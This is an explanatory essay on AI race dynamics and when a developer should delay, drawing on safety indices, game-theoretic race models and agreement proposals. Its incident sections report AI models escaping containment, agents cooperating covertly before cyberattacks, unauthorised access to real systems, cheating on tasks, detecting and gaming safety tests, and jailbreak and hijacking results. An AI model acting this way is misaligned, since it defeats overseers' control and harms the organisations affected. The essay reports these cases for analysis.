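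Openly withdrawing from an agreement is less dangerous than secretly breaching it, because the other side learns of a withdrawal at once and can restart its own work. In the timing model, a withdrawal returns λ to what it would be without the agreement, but does not count as a crossing.

The most detailed proposal for an AI agreement is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project set out in *AI 2040*. The United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, open their AI research to each other and develop AI slowly under inspection. They would pause development in 2035, with AI at the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. *AI 2040* presents this as a recommendation, not a forecast, and the AI Futures Project does not expect whoever leads a race to slow down alone.

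They put the chance that the deal would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48%, Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. At a constant rate, that is about 6.5% a year. This is close to the 7% from the historical cases, but the two figures measure different things, so their closeness doesn't confirm either. Friedman also doubts that the deal would be signed at all. Plan A would attract China by giving its companies access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would be least likely to accept.

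### Secret programmes

The AI Futures Project is less worried about secret projects than about politics. It argues that nearly all of the relevant chips sit in large data centres or appear in sales records. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that the two governments could account for 98.5% of existing chips, and that a project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the proposal for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, also report that a secret project could not keep pace with the open ones.

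The long delay comes from an estimate of how much research depends on computing power. A member of the team estimates in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, a post on open questions, that a tenfold cut in computing power would make the final acceleration of AI progress six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. If a second tenfold cut had the same effect, a project with a hundredth of the usual computing power would be about 36 times slower. Work that would take a full-sized programme four months would take that project 12 years, or four to 21 years across the range. The post also reports that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and that substantial uncertainty remains.

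This seems to conflict with Gan's estimate that a secret programme would take six to 12 months to catch up during most of the supportable period. The main difference is how much of its computing power a cheating country can use. In Gan's model, the country runs its whole research programme in secret and its stock of chips keeps growing. Under Plan A, inspectors would control almost all of its chips, including new ones. The other side would have years to respond if the inspections work, but only months if they fail badly.

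The two analyses also use different endpoints. Gan's follower only has to match the frozen leader, which it does mostly by copying. The AI Futures Project asks how long a secret project would need to go far beyond the frontier, where there is nothing left to copy. A small secret programme could therefore catch up within a year or so and still be many years from a crossing. The crossing date is the one that matters for λ, unless catching up would itself give the cheating country a decisive advantage.

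An estimate for an agreement can add the risk from secret breaches to the risk from open collapse. Suppose that governments attempt secret breaches at a rate of 5% a year, that 68% of attempts get no timely response, and that 30% of those lead to a crossing before anyone else can act. Secret breaches then contribute about 1% a year. Suppose also that the agreement collapses openly at a rate of 6.5% a year, and that λ would be 10% a year without it. Over the first three years, the world would spend about 9% of the time without an agreement, which adds another 0.9% a year. The total is about 2% a year, compared with 10% without an agreement.

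The 5% and 30% are placeholders, and the 10% may be too low for a late collapse. The AI Futures Project's post cites Tom Davidson's criticism that Plan A would build up a large stock of computing power that governments could quickly redirect to a race if the agreement failed. If he is right, λ would be higher after a collapse than it was before the agreement, and the longer the stock had been growing, the higher λ would be.

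## Judging how much more dangerous the rival would be

In the extended formula, a rival's crossing counts against waiting only through the excess risk, q − r. Nobody can measure q or r yet, because no developer has crossed. An estimator has to judge them from developers' precautions, how their current models behave in tests, and their past accidents.

### Ratings of safety practices

The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological risks. It covers nine companies, using 37 indicators in six domains and evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the domains they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades, counting an A as 4 points and an F as 0.

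| Company | Country | Overall score | Grade for existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F |

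The existential safety grade comes closest to what r and q measure, because it covers a company's plans and controls for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. But the companies' grades barely differ. The index gives some reason to think that the top three take more care than the rest, but little reason to think that any of the three is much less likely than the other two to cause a catastrophe.

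A developer's nationality is a poor guide to its score. Z.ai and Alibaba rank above xAI and Mistral, and also did better than Meta on harms from current models.

The index also rewards disclosure. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, so a company that takes precautions without disclosing them will score badly. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not return the institute's survey. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims or easily tell poor transparency from poor practice. It also could not assess how well companies protect their model weights. The index does not cover Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models.

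### Tests of safeguards

In September 2025, the American standards agency NIST compared how readily American models and models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek help with harmful requests. When testers used a common jailbreak (a technique for getting around a model's refusals), DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions meant to hijack them.

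By July 2026 the evidence was more mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model refused most malicious cyber requests, even under a jailbreak, and that publicly available hijacking attacks never succeeded against it. But the model refused none of ten tasks that involved building a software exploit. It also answered sensitive biological questions much more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

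Later that month, in tests by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. The tests did not compare its safeguards with those of the American models, because the testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability.

Developers within one country also differ widely. Arena, the company behind the vote-based ratings, gave 15 open-weight models 735 dangerous requests taken from real conversations. According to 凤凰网's *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026), a Chinese news report, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro complied in 8.4% of runs, and a model from MiniMax, another Chinese developer, complied in 44.2%. Arena has not yet tested closed models this way.

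Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, includes a measure of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while two Google models released within a week of each other cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%. The two Google scores differ more from each other than the lower one differs from OpenAI's, so a single model's score is weak evidence about its developer. Cawley (2026) reported in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that Anthropic's newest models, like OpenAI's, were far less likely to cheat.

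Refusal tests mostly measure whether an outsider could misuse the model. A developer could train its model to refuse every request about weapons and still lose control of a much more capable successor. The cheating test is more relevant to loss of control, but it covers only minor tasks and current models. Models may also behave better when they detect that they are being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never detecting tests to detecting them nearly as often as American models. Good scores from either country are therefore weaker evidence of safety than they used to be.

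### Incident records

The leading American companies have already failed to contain their own models. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems, and OpenAI revealed days later that its models were responsible. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes this attack and similar break-ins by Anthropic's models. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had been communicating and cooperating before the attack. The Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence before any of this became public, so its grades for the two companies do not reflect it.

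Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs of a separate test, in which UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access.

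*China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported a security firm's finding that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had broken out of a British government testing environment.

A count of published incidents is a bad measure of relative danger because it depends on how hard each developer looks. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four cases. The company then scanned 481 million and found nothing else as serious. Suppose one developer has ten incidents and finds 80% of them, while another has 40 and finds 10%. If both publish everything they find, the first will report eight and the second four, although the second has had four times as many. The records do establish that r is not negligible for the companies with the best grades.

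### Developers judging themselves

A developer deciding whether to wait has to estimate both its own risk and its rival's, and it has obvious reasons to judge itself safer. It knows its own precautions in detail but sees mainly its rival's failures. If every developer reasons this way, they will all hurry to build the technology first.

Suppose two developers each start with a risk of 20% and lower it at a rate of 20% a year. The background hazard is 0.05% a year and λ is 30%. Neither is ever more dangerous than the other, so both should wait until their risk has fallen to about 0.25%. But if each expects the other to stay at 20%, each will calculate that it should cross at 12%.

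The same mistake can support the standard argument for racing. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), a philosophical critique, sets out that argument as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone, so racing is better whatever the other side does. But the 0 reflects a belief that the other side's victory would be terrible. A side that thought its rival was about as careful as itself might value the rival's victory at more than 2, and then it would no longer want to race just because the rival did.

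A developer can calculate how confident it must be that a rival is more dangerous before going ahead. When its own risk is 10%, waiting removes 2 percentage points a year. With λ at 30%, going ahead is better only if the rival is at least 6.5 points more dangerous. If the developer thinks the rival's risk is either 20% or the same as its own, it should go ahead only if it is at least 65% sure of the higher figure. When five companies each believe they are the most careful, at least four are wrong, so a company should want outside evidence before claiming that much confidence.

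Such evidence is hard to get, even for a company that publishes a lot. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated as low the risk that its models would cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their makers did not intend. The rating rested partly on the claim that the models were very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic had failed to notice. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the rating for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

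Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. This matters a great deal for r because limited ability cannot make a superintelligent system safe. The low rating for current models is therefore little evidence about the risk at a crossing.

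Their review was brief and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing. METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

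In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. A company that worries about λ therefore has a reason to withhold the evidence outsiders need to judge r.

The experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute's index also doubt that the leaders are careful enough. They counted Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which are filters against misuse, among several companies' constructive efforts on existential safety, but judged those efforts "entirely inadequate". The index ranks Anthropic first of nine companies, but even the most careful company can be unsafe. The experts' verdict is some evidence that r is high, but it does not show that q − r is small, since the rivals may be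 worse.

### Losing control and misusing control

People who call a rival more dangerous may mean that it is more likely to lose control of its AI, or that it would use a controllable AI for bad ends. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list these as separate risks. They also have different remedies, because better safety research helps a developer keep control but does not change what the developer wants.

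Let c be the chance of losing control and u the chance that a developer who keeps control uses it to cause a catastrophe. The total risk is

c + (1 − c) × u.

People who agree on the facts about a rival can still disagree about whether to wait, because they weigh the outcomes differently. Suppose, for illustration, that c is 10% for both developers, while u is 2% for the decider and 20% for the rival. The total risks are 11.8% and 28%, so the excess risk is about 16 points, all of it from misuse. If misuse would lead to a lasting dictatorship, and the estimator considers that half as bad as extinction, the excess falls to about 8 points. If the estimator counts only loss of control, the excess is zero.

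Arguments about authoritarian states mostly concern u. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls the prospect of the Chinese Communist Party leading in AI one of the greatest threats to a good outcome. Authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and powerful AI could remove that need. The post also addresses c, reporting that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. This is stronger evidence of poor disclosure than of poor control.

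u can be as large as this argument requires only if the winner could dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being first would guarantee this, and point out that losing is much less frightening if others could still catch up. They also note that the usual case for racing is about national self-interest. A government that counts only its own citizens may treat foreign domination as a catastrophe even if the world as a whole would fare no worse. It will then use a higher q than someone who counts everyone.

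The decider's own u is not zero either. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all moved away from earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026. Military use is not necessarily misuse, but these changes show that a company's current limits may not last.

Chinese leaders have said that they take the risk of losing control of AI seriously. In Shanghai on 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping said that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation", according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* also quotes him calling for monitoring and emergency response systems to "ensure that artificial intelligence always remains under human control". A month earlier, a vice minister had paraphrased Xi as promising to manage AI risks and explore cooperation on oversight.

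ChinaTalk's writers, who follow Chinese technology policy, disagree about how much this means. One sees signs of genuine concern. Another suspects that the speech was aimed at foreigners, like Xi's 2017 defence of open trade, which China soon followed with economic coercion of several neighbours. A third points out that Moonshot released Kimi K3 apparently without close government scrutiny. Even if the concern is sincere, it mainly lowers the estimate of c, because a government can be determined to keep AI under human control and still use it for repression.

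### When safety methods spread

The earlier examples kept the rival's risk fixed while the decider became safer. If safety methods spread, the rival's risk falls too. A simple assumption is that it stays a fixed multiple M of the decider's, so that q = M × r. The excess risk is then (M − 1) × r, and with own risk falling at a rate k, waiting pays while

k × r > b × (1 − r) + λ × (M − 1) × r.

Apart from the small background term, both sides are proportional to r, so the decision depends mainly on whether k exceeds λ(M − 1) and very little on how dangerous the technology is. The table uses k = 20% and b = 0.05% a year.

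| Rival's risk as a multiple of the decider's | Own risk at which to stop waiting, λ = 10% | Own risk at which to stop waiting, λ = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| 1.5 | 0.33% | 1.0% |
| 1.6 | 0.36% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 0.50% | Waiting never pays |
| 3 | Waiting never pays | Waiting never pays |

With λ at 30%, a rival twice as dangerous adds 0.3r a year to the risk of waiting, while safety work removes only 0.2r. A rival 1.5 times as dangerous adds 0.15r, so waiting is worthwhile until the decider's own risk falls to about 1%. For a decider that starts at 20% risk, however, the chance of a good outcome is 80% if it crosses at once and only about 82% if it is prepared to wait that long. The rival would almost certainly cross during such a long wait, after about three years on average, and most of the benefit comes from the rival becoming safer before it crosses.

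The available evidence doesn't show whether the multiple, M, is 1.5 or 2. In the NIST test, DeepSeek's model complied with malicious requests about 12 times as often as American models. Anthropic's score on the safety index is three times Z.ai's. Nobody knows how compliance rates or safety scores translate into the chance of catastrophe, so neither ratio is an estimate of M. Anyone estimating the risk should try several values of M and report whether the decision changes.

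The multiple can also help weigh a claim by Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic set out to start a "Race to the Top". He says other companies can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and that they copy its practices to compete for staff and customers. He distinguishes this from rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

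If the claim is right, the benefit could be considerable. For example, when both developers start at 20% and λ is 30%, the decider's best plan gives an 84% chance of a good outcome if the rival never improves, as calculated earlier. If the rival adopts every safety improvement immediately, the best plan gives about 88%, and the decider has almost no reason to hurry.

Rivals take time to adopt improvements. If the rival applies each one L years after the decider, the multiple M is e^(kL). M is 1.22 for a lag of one year, 1.49 for two years and about 2 for three and a half years. At this arrival rate, waiting can be worthwhile only if rivals adopt the methods within about two and a half years.

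Amodei's evidence comes mostly from experience. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and Amodei says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. The Future of Life Institute found that five American companies, including Anthropic, had published or updated fuller safety frameworks. But legal deadlines were approaching in the United States and Europe, so the companies may not have been following another company's example. Mistral and the three Chinese companies in the index had no published framework. The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause, so companies can also converge on a lower standard.

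Leading the field gives Anthropic more influence over other companies, but Amodei admits that it also speeds the field up, which could cancel the benefit. If Anthropic's example lowered M from 2 to 1.5 but its pace raised λ from 30% to 40%, waiting would still never be worthwhile.

Amodei also writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Publishing safety methods does little to address that concern. If better methods cut an authoritarian rival's chance of losing control from 30% to 10%, and u stays at 20%, its total risk falls from 44% to 28%. But the part due to misuse rises from 14% to 18%, because the rival is more likely to have a system that obeys it.

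## Allowing for how rivals respond to a delay

A delay can change the arrival rate, λ. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, take this exchange as a sign that each company would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do.

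If that is right, λ will be lower during a delay that the others join. But rivals might also carry on as before, or speed up because first place has become easier to win. Several models of races address this. Their conclusions follow from assumptions about what competitors want, so the models are mainly useful for showing which facts about a rival matter.

### How competition reduces care

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race to build AI in which teams can go faster by neglecting safety. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The chance of disaster is 1 − s, where s is the winning team's safety level. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another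 team's success at 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between teams. If e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

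s = µ / (e × n).

Each team is therefore less careful when there are more teams, because it is less likely to be the one whose carelessness matters.

The table applies the paper's formulas with µ set to 2, so teams can differ in capability by up to twice the most that a team can gain by abandoning safety.

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
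|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More information makes a disaster more likely in this example. When capabilities are public, the leading team's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a close race is very dangerous. Teams that know nothing about capabilities cannot tell when a race is close. However, public information can be safer than private information when enmity and µ are both low.

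More teams usually raise the risk too, but they can lower it when each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take the largest risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. At an enmity of 0.5, five teams are safer than two once µ exceeds about 3.8.

A company that leaves the race could therefore make the remaining companies more careful. With public capabilities and an enmity of 0.5, going from five teams to four lowers the risk from 45% to 39%. That assumes the departing team was like the others. If it was the most careful one, its departure could raise the risk instead.

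In the model, somebody always builds the AI and no team can wait, which is its main weakness here. It can therefore help an estimator judge how a delay affects the rival's risk, q, but not whether a rival would stop.

### Stopping when a rival can see it

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two equally advanced companies develop a technology at the same speed, and each chooses when to stop for good. Progress at the frontier risks a disaster that would end both companies' profits, and this risk disappears once both have stopped. Each company's profits rise as its own technology advances and fall as its rival's does.

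A company whose rival has just stopped will continue as long as the proportional rate at which further progress raises its profits exceeds the hazard of losing them. Eventually the hazard is larger, and the company prefers to stop too. If both companies are still racing at that point, either can end the race by stopping, because the other will see this immediately and have no reason to continue. Both know this, so neither goes further. The race still goes at least as far as a company would take the technology if its rival had never started developing it.

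This limit may still be very dangerous. In one of the paper's illustrations, each company can raise its profits at a rate of 0.8 per unit of time by advancing, and the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows. The companies stop when the hazard reaches 0.8, and by then the accumulated chance of disaster is 78%. At the lower limit, the chance is 44%. These companies count only their own lost future profits as the harm from a disaster, so a company that cared about everyone's survival would stop sooner.

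Slow detection can change the result, because a company that stops first loses ground until its rival notices. If that takes too long, neither company gains by stopping first, and racing until disaster can be stable. In another illustration, a continuing race would end in disaster after one unit of time on average. Stopping first is still worthwhile unless detection takes more than 15 units on average, so companies that are sure of each other's rationality can stop even when detection is very slow. When detection is fast enough, both eventually stop, but each would rather stop second, so they go somewhat past the limit while waiting for each other. The excess shrinks roughly in proportion to the time detection takes.

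Doubt about the rival is more damaging. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each company might be of a type that never stops, whatever happens. With the same illustrative values and an average detection time of two units, their formulas give three zones:

- If each company thinks there is less than a 9% chance that its rival is rational, neither ever stops and disaster is certain.
- Between 9% and 17%, rational companies might stop together at once or race forever, depending on what each expects of the other.
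- Above 17%, stopping first becomes worthwhile if the rival seems too likely to hold out. At 50%, the chance that two rational companies race forever is at most about 4%.

The thresholds are low because racing on is very likely to end in disaster in this example, so a company gives up little by stopping. If racing were less dangerous, a company would need more trust in its rival before stopping. Even at 50%, half of all rivals never stop, and the other company cannot prevent the disaster they cause.

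Better monitoring can make matters worse when trust is low. At a trust level of about 8%, rational companies can stop together if news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive. If news arrives sooner, each company is tempted to keep racing until it sees that the other has stopped, so the joint stop fails. Stopping first becomes attractive only when news arrives within about 0.6 units.

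Two of the model's assumptions are doubtful for an AI pause. The first is that stopping is permanent, when companies can resume after a pause. Fudenberg and Koh note that threats to resume could support an earlier stop, but could also sustain races past the limit. The second is that the danger ends when development does. If existing systems stay dangerous, a company that stops still bears most of the risk, so only the additional danger from further progress gives it a reason to stop. A higher level of existing danger can then prolong the race, because each company has less to lose by continuing.

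An estimator can use the probability that the rival is of the responsive type. The higher that probability, the more a visible stop should lower λ.

### Whether a shared catastrophe deters a race

David Tan's model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* implies that a worse possible catastrophe need not make competitors more cautious. In it, two countries can each deploy a powerful AI. The first to do so wins a prize if the AI is safe, but both suffer if it isn't.

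Suppose deploying first costs 10 and wins a prize worth 100 unless there is a catastrophe, which has a 20% chance of happening and would cost each country 1,000. A country that deploys first can expect 80 − 200 − 10, or −130. A country whose rival deploys first can expect −200. Deploying first is better by 70, even though it has an expected loss. If the catastrophe would cost 10,000 instead, the two values are −1,930 and −2,000. The difference is still 70, because the expected cost of the catastrophe is the same whichever country deploys first. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of conditions in which countries deploy at an expected loss. This range gets larger as the catastrophe gets worse.

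This is the case where q equals r in the timing model's notation. Equal risks remove the reason to hurry in that model, because the only goal there is a good outcome for everyone. The countries in Tan's model also want the prize, so when the risks are equal and the catastrophe cancels out, only the prize affects whether they hurry.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model, two countries choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace with less priority on reducing risk. Exactly one of them develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. If the perceived downsides of accelerating outweigh the advantage of being first, mutual restraint becomes more stable, though the countries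 may still race.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose first place is worth 100 and second place 20. A country that accelerates alone always wins; otherwise, each of the two countries has an even chance. Any acceleration adds risk that lowers each country's payoff by 50.

| | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 60 | −30 |
| Accelerate | 50 | 10 |

A developer does better by matching its rival, whether the rival holds back or accelerates. Mutual restraint is stable here whenever the added risk lowers the payoff by more than 40, but mutual racing is stable too.

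In the right-hand column, the loss of 50 applies whatever the country does, so it cancels, as in Tan's model. It matters only in the left-hand column, where the country's own decision determines whether anyone takes the risk. The two papers therefore differ in what they assume about the rival. Tan says that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, while in Tan's model the opponent is already accelerating. So the prospect of a large catastrophe can deter a country only if its rival would also hold back.

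Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma of this kind rather than a prisoner's dilemma. They start from two assumptions that often motivate racing, namely that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. These assumptions also imply that a race could bring war or a loss of control, so states that want to survive should prefer to cooperate. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that adding cumulative existential risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

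The cancellation in Tan's model is also fragile, because it is exact only if the rival would deploy at the same level of risk. Suppose the rival would not be ready for another year, and safety research would lower the chance of catastrophe to 15% by then. If a catastrophe means a loss of 1,000, the expected loss from waiting is 150, and going first is better by only 20. If it means a loss of 10,000, the expected loss from waiting is 1,500, but waiting is better by 430. The size of the catastrophe therefore matters again, and a larger one favours waiting.

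The opposite happens if the country thinks its rival is less careful. If the rival's risk is 30% instead of 20%, and a catastrophe counts as a loss of 1,000, the extra risk adds 100 to the advantage of going first. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". It grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the people most worried about disaster may have the strongest motive to race, provided they trust themselves more than they trust their rivals.

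A decider can also change the rival's incentives by promising to share the benefits of a safe AI. In the first example, if the second country received 44% of those benefits, neither country would gain by deploying first. The promise would lower λ only if the rival believed it, and a country that expects its opponent to use AI to dominate it probably would not believe it.

### What rivals know about each other

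Abraham and colleagues cite work by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) as showing that changing what competitors know can promote cooperation in a race, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of capabilities adds to the danger. These findings seem to conflict, but the effect of information about a rival depends on its subject, which can be how capable the rival is, whether it has stopped or how soon it will finish.

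Knowing that a rival has stopped usually helps, since it lets the other side stop without falling behind. It also helps to know that a rival is years from finishing, because, Tan argues, a leader with reliable evidence of this could ignore competitive pressure and concentrate on safety. But the same monitoring could reveal to a country that it is about to lose, and it might then deploy an unsafe system early. A decider that announces a delay should therefore make the stop easy to verify, but be more careful about revealing how little work remains.

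This has a cost for the estimator. If the leader hides how close it is, rivals may overestimate its progress and hurry anyway.

### Whether fear of a rival creates one

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country that races makes its opponent more likely to race. They change two values in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. The value of mutual racing falls from 2 to 1 because of the catastrophic risks, and the value of racing alone falls from 4 to 3 because the winner might not achieve lasting dominance. Mutual restraint stays at 3, and holding back alone stays at 0.

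Racing is then no better than restraint if the opponent holds back, but it is still better if the opponent races. On these numbers, a country has no reason to hold back unless doing so makes its opponent less likely to race. Let x be the chance that the opponent races if the country holds back, and y the chance if the country races. Holding back has an expected value of 3(1 − x), and racing 3 − 2y, so restraint is better when y is more than 1.5 times x. For example, if the opponent would race with 40% probability against a restrained country and 90% against a racing one, restraint is worth 1.8 and racing 1.2. The paper's values are meant only to rank the outcomes, so the factor of 1.5 is not an estimate, but the argument still requires y to exceed x by some factor.

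Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give two reasons to expect that a country's decision to race influences its opponent's. First, a country that races may convince its opponent that only racing can prevent defeat, or that mutual restraint is impossible. Second, a country that is not racing can use other means to stop an opponent from racing, such as deterrence and offers of cooperation. They take no position on what to do if the opponent is certain to race regardless.

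They also argued in 2025 that no true race was under way. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and many developers released their models' weights. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write that China still does not appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they warn the United States against provoking it. They see a *security dilemma*, in which one state's steps to protect itself alarm another. AI makes the dilemma worse because nobody can count AI capability the way they can count missiles, so each side can easily overestimate the other.

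If this argument is right, some of the λ that American forecasters attribute to China is a response to American speed. Reassurance can reduce a government's fear of domination, but the argument applies less well to companies, which would still compete for customers, investors and profit. Reassurance would also fail with a government that had already decided to race in secret.

### A pause as a signal

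Supporters of unilateral pauses argue that one company's pause would influence governments and other developers. If a leading developer gave up large revenues because it thought its next model was too dangerous, its decision would be hard to dismiss as publicity-seeking. Legislators would want an explanation, and employees at other laboratories would ask why their own company thought it could continue safely. Foreign governments might become more willing to negotiate.

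How strongly a pause signals danger depends on how often the company would pause without good reason. Suppose outsiders think there is a 10% chance that the company's next model is unacceptably dangerous, and that the company would pause half the time if it were. If the company would pause only 1% of the time when the model wasn't dangerous, a pause should raise the outsiders' estimate to 85%. If it would pause 20% of the time in that case, perhaps because it hoped for regulations that would hurt its competitors, the estimate should rise only to 22%. An expensive pause is more convincing because a company is less likely to make one without good reason.

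Even a costly pause might persuade few people without evidence. If the company said only that its safety methods were inadequate, outsiders would not know what had gone wrong, and rivals could say that their own methods were better. The company would do more to slow others if it showed independent testers the problem and the same problem turned up in competitors' models. Rivals might also learn from some of that evidence how to build more capable systems, so the company would have to choose what to disclose.

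Relying on a signal to bring λ down is also difficult because new laws and treaties take months or years, while competitors can respond within days. The conditional pauses that Irving defends reduce this problem, because the company can resume if nobody follows.

### Competitors taking the market

Opponents of a unilateral pause usually argue that competitors would take the pausing developer's customers and continue. Anthropic gave a similar reason for no longer promising to pause alone.

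Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, models two companies that improve their AI systems over time, with more than half the market going to the first to release. Each releases earlier than it would without a competitor, because waiting risks losing first place, and the larger the first-mover advantage, the earlier the release. Suppose that quality starts at zero, each year of development closes about 39% of the remaining gap to a perfect system, and companies discount future profits at 10% a year. A company alone in the market would release after 3.6 years. With two companies, the release comes after about seven months if the first gets 70% of the market, and after about 20 months if it gets 55%. The reply about competitors is therefore stronger where early customers stay with their supplier than where they can easily switch.

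Qi also finds that voluntary commitments can hold if they are public and competitors can detect a breach. But a compulsory waiting period before release can backfire. In the model, development stops when the wait begins, so companies declare their systems finished earlier to keep their place. With a three-month wait and 70% of the market at stake, they still release after seven months, but the systems have had only about four months of development. This result disappears if developers can keep improving a system while they wait, as they could under many proposed rules. It also applies only to product releases, and a company could cross by using a system internally.

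Losing a market affects λ only through what competitors do with the extra revenue. Suppose five equal companies share the market, one pauses, and its customers split evenly among the other four. Each competitor's revenue rises by a quarter. Parrack's figures roughly imply that research speed grows with the square root of computing power. If so, and if each competitor could buy a quarter more computing power for research, each would work about 12% faster. A catch-up time of 12 months would fall to about 10.7 months. The effect could be smaller, since chips are scarce and the paused company could still sell its existing models. It could be larger if researchers left the paused company for its competitors and took their knowledge with them.

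So the cost raised in the reply is real but fairly modest on these assumptions. The paused company would also stop producing new advances for others to copy, which would help offset that cost.

### Estimating λ with and without the delay

An estimator should estimate λ twice, once assuming the decider goes at full speed and once assuming it delays. The waiting condition uses the delay estimate, since it concerns what rivals do while the decider waits. The full-speed estimate is still necessary if the decider has work left to do, because a rival might cross first even without a delay.

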